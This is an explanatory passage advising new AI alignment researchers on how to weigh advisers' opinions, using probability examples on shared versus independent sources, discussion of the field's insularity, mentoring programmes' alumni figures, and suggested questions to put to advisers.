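The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five advisers are right. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four advisers from the five. If all five got their opinion from the same person, the majority is right only as often as that person is.

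| Advisers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five who judge independently, each right 60% of the time | 68% |
| Five who repeat one source, which is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Three who repeat one source and two who judge independently | 60% |
| The same five, with the three who share a source counted as one vote | 65% |
| Five who judge independently, each right 40% of the time | 32% |

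In the third row, the two independent advisers make no difference, because the other three always outvote them. Counting sources instead of people gives them some influence. The last row shows that when most people in a field are wrong about a question, asking more of them makes the answer worse.

Unanimous advice is stronger evidence than a single opinion only if the advisers are independent. If two answers seem equally likely beforehand and each adviser is right 60% of the time, five independent advisers who agree have an 88% chance of being right. If the five share a source, the chance is still 60%, because they would have agreed anyway. When independent advisers split three to two, the majority also has a 60% chance of being right, the same as a single adviser.

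The same problem came up in the comments on Shlegeris's post. Shlegeris had written that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism. Ngo replied that this isn't true of questions where the movement is systematically wrong, and that nobody inside will notice because they share the mistake. David Manheim added that outside opinions are more valuable in such cases, even if outsiders are slightly less accurate on average.

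Whether adding less accurate outsiders improves on a shared source depends on how much less accurate they are. If the shared source is right 60% of the time and two independent outsiders are each right 58% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right 63% of the time. If the outsiders are each right only 55% of the time, the vote does no better than the shared source alone.

The example is simplified, since real research questions have more than two answers and nobody knows how often any adviser is right. But it suggests the useful habit of asking where an adviser's opinion came from before counting it.

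### A small community

Alignment researchers may share more sources than most scientists. Transformer describes a field in which the same people live, work and socialise together, mostly around San Francisco and London, and rely on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, and provides most of Transformer's funding. Donors from the same circle pay for much of new researchers' training, including MATS.

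Some habits that keep outsiders away are practical. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

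Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gives the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability as an example of a whole group going wrong together. He blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work.

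Hendrycks may be right about why the topic grew, since SAEs attracted a great deal of effort before anyone showed that they beat simpler methods. But he favours a rival approach, so a newcomer should discount his advice as they would that of anyone who favours a particular approach. Much of the evidence against SAEs also came from interpretability researchers. Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results and changed direction, which suggests that it could see its own mistakes.

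Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming in AI systems with the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They note that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous. The group wants stricter standards of evidence because it takes the risk seriously.

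Insularity has advantages too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is very slow compared with the pace of leading AI companies. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. A researcher who posts a result on a forum may get detailed criticism within days. But the critics will often share the researcher's assumptions and may miss mistakes that an outsider would notice.

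### Mentoring programmes and their alumni

Most newcomers who get regular advice from senior researchers now get it through a programme. In 2023, Ngo described alignment as short of mentors, but by 2026 much more supervision was available. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 mentored projects in a single part-time, remote round, and Anthropic had taken more than 200 people through its fellowship since early 2025.

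The programmes report that most of their alumni stay in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley, reports that over 80% of its first cohort are in full-time safety jobs. Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship.

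These figures come from organisations that are recruiting, and they depend on who answered the surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey in which 78% of 72 respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or on their own. Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment research, to about 90%, if all of them were. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which covers a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that successful alumni were much more likely to take part and that respondents' accounts of what MATS did for them are subjective.

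Only one respondent (1.4%) to the 2024 alumni survey said they had moved to capability research. A fuller version of the results lists three alumni who had chosen that description by September, two of whom work on pretraining at Anthropic. One of the two describes the job as "Alignment and pretraining", which suggests that even people doing the work find the categories hard to apply.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done another fellowship. After MATS, 6.9% went on to a further fellowship, compared with 20.2% after ERA, a smaller programme. A second fellowship could give someone a mentor with different views, which would help them form their own. It could also mean that they hadn't found a job, and the data doesn't distinguish the two.

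Individual mentors can have a large influence. According to Wiblin, by 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* says a good match with a particular mentor often matters more than an applicant's background. If so, choosing a mentor deserves at least as much thought as choosing a programme. No programme seems to have measured whether its fellows leave with their own views or mostly their mentor's.

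### Whom to ask and what to ask

Nanda's test for deferring to someone is whether they would find out if they were wrong. He would trust a Cambridge mathematician about a theorem, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, but not about the best way to teach mathematics, because the mathematician has probably never tried the alternatives.

Alignment researchers get good feedback on some steps in a path to impact and almost none on others. Experienced researchers often know whether an experiment is sound, and students should usually defer to them on that. The people who run safety checks at an AI company are better placed to say whether the company would adopt a method. Nobody has had feedback on whether a method carries over to systems that don't exist yet, so on that question an adviser's argument matters more than their reputation.

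The student with the control project might therefore ask someone who works on control, someone who left the area, a security specialist with no ties to the field, and an engineer who would have to run the system. Four people from one research group would be easier to find, but would probably count as one or two sources. Useful questions include:

- If this project went as well as it possibly could, how would it make powerful AI safer?
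- What is your biggest disagreement with other researchers, and what would change your mind?
- Who has tried this before, and what did they not publish?
- Would you spend your own time on this project, or do you just think somebody should?
- What would you advise if I couldn't join your team?

The question about unpublished work is especially useful to ask people at AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Researchers may be able to say in conversation that an approach failed, even if no paper records it.

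Advisers also need permission to be discouraging, because without it most people will be polite. Rogers-Smith suggests asking people for their honest opinion of whether you are on track, and telling them how much it would help to hear early that you should switch to something else.

When advisers disagree, the student can go back to the table and find the claim they disagree about. Suppose one says the project is pointless because companies won't pay for the extra checking, and another says they will. The student will learn more by asking several companies what they spend on monitoring now, and what would make them spend more, than by getting a third opinion on the whole project.

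Averaging the advisers' opinions can go wrong even when the student trusts them equally. *Ingroup Deference* gives the example of a new plan that its inventor thinks has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. That is too low, because if the inventor is right, the chance and the payoff are both high. The correct value is $455, the average of the inventor's expected value of $900 and the experts' $10. An unpopular project can therefore be worth trying even if it will probably fail, although an inventor who overrates its chances may overrate the payoff too.

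The student won't be able to settle some disagreements before the project starts, such as when one adviser expects a sudden jump in AI's abilities and the other doesn't. They can choose the assumption they find more convincing, write down that the project depends on it, and ask both advisers what they would expect to see in the next year if that assumption were wrong.
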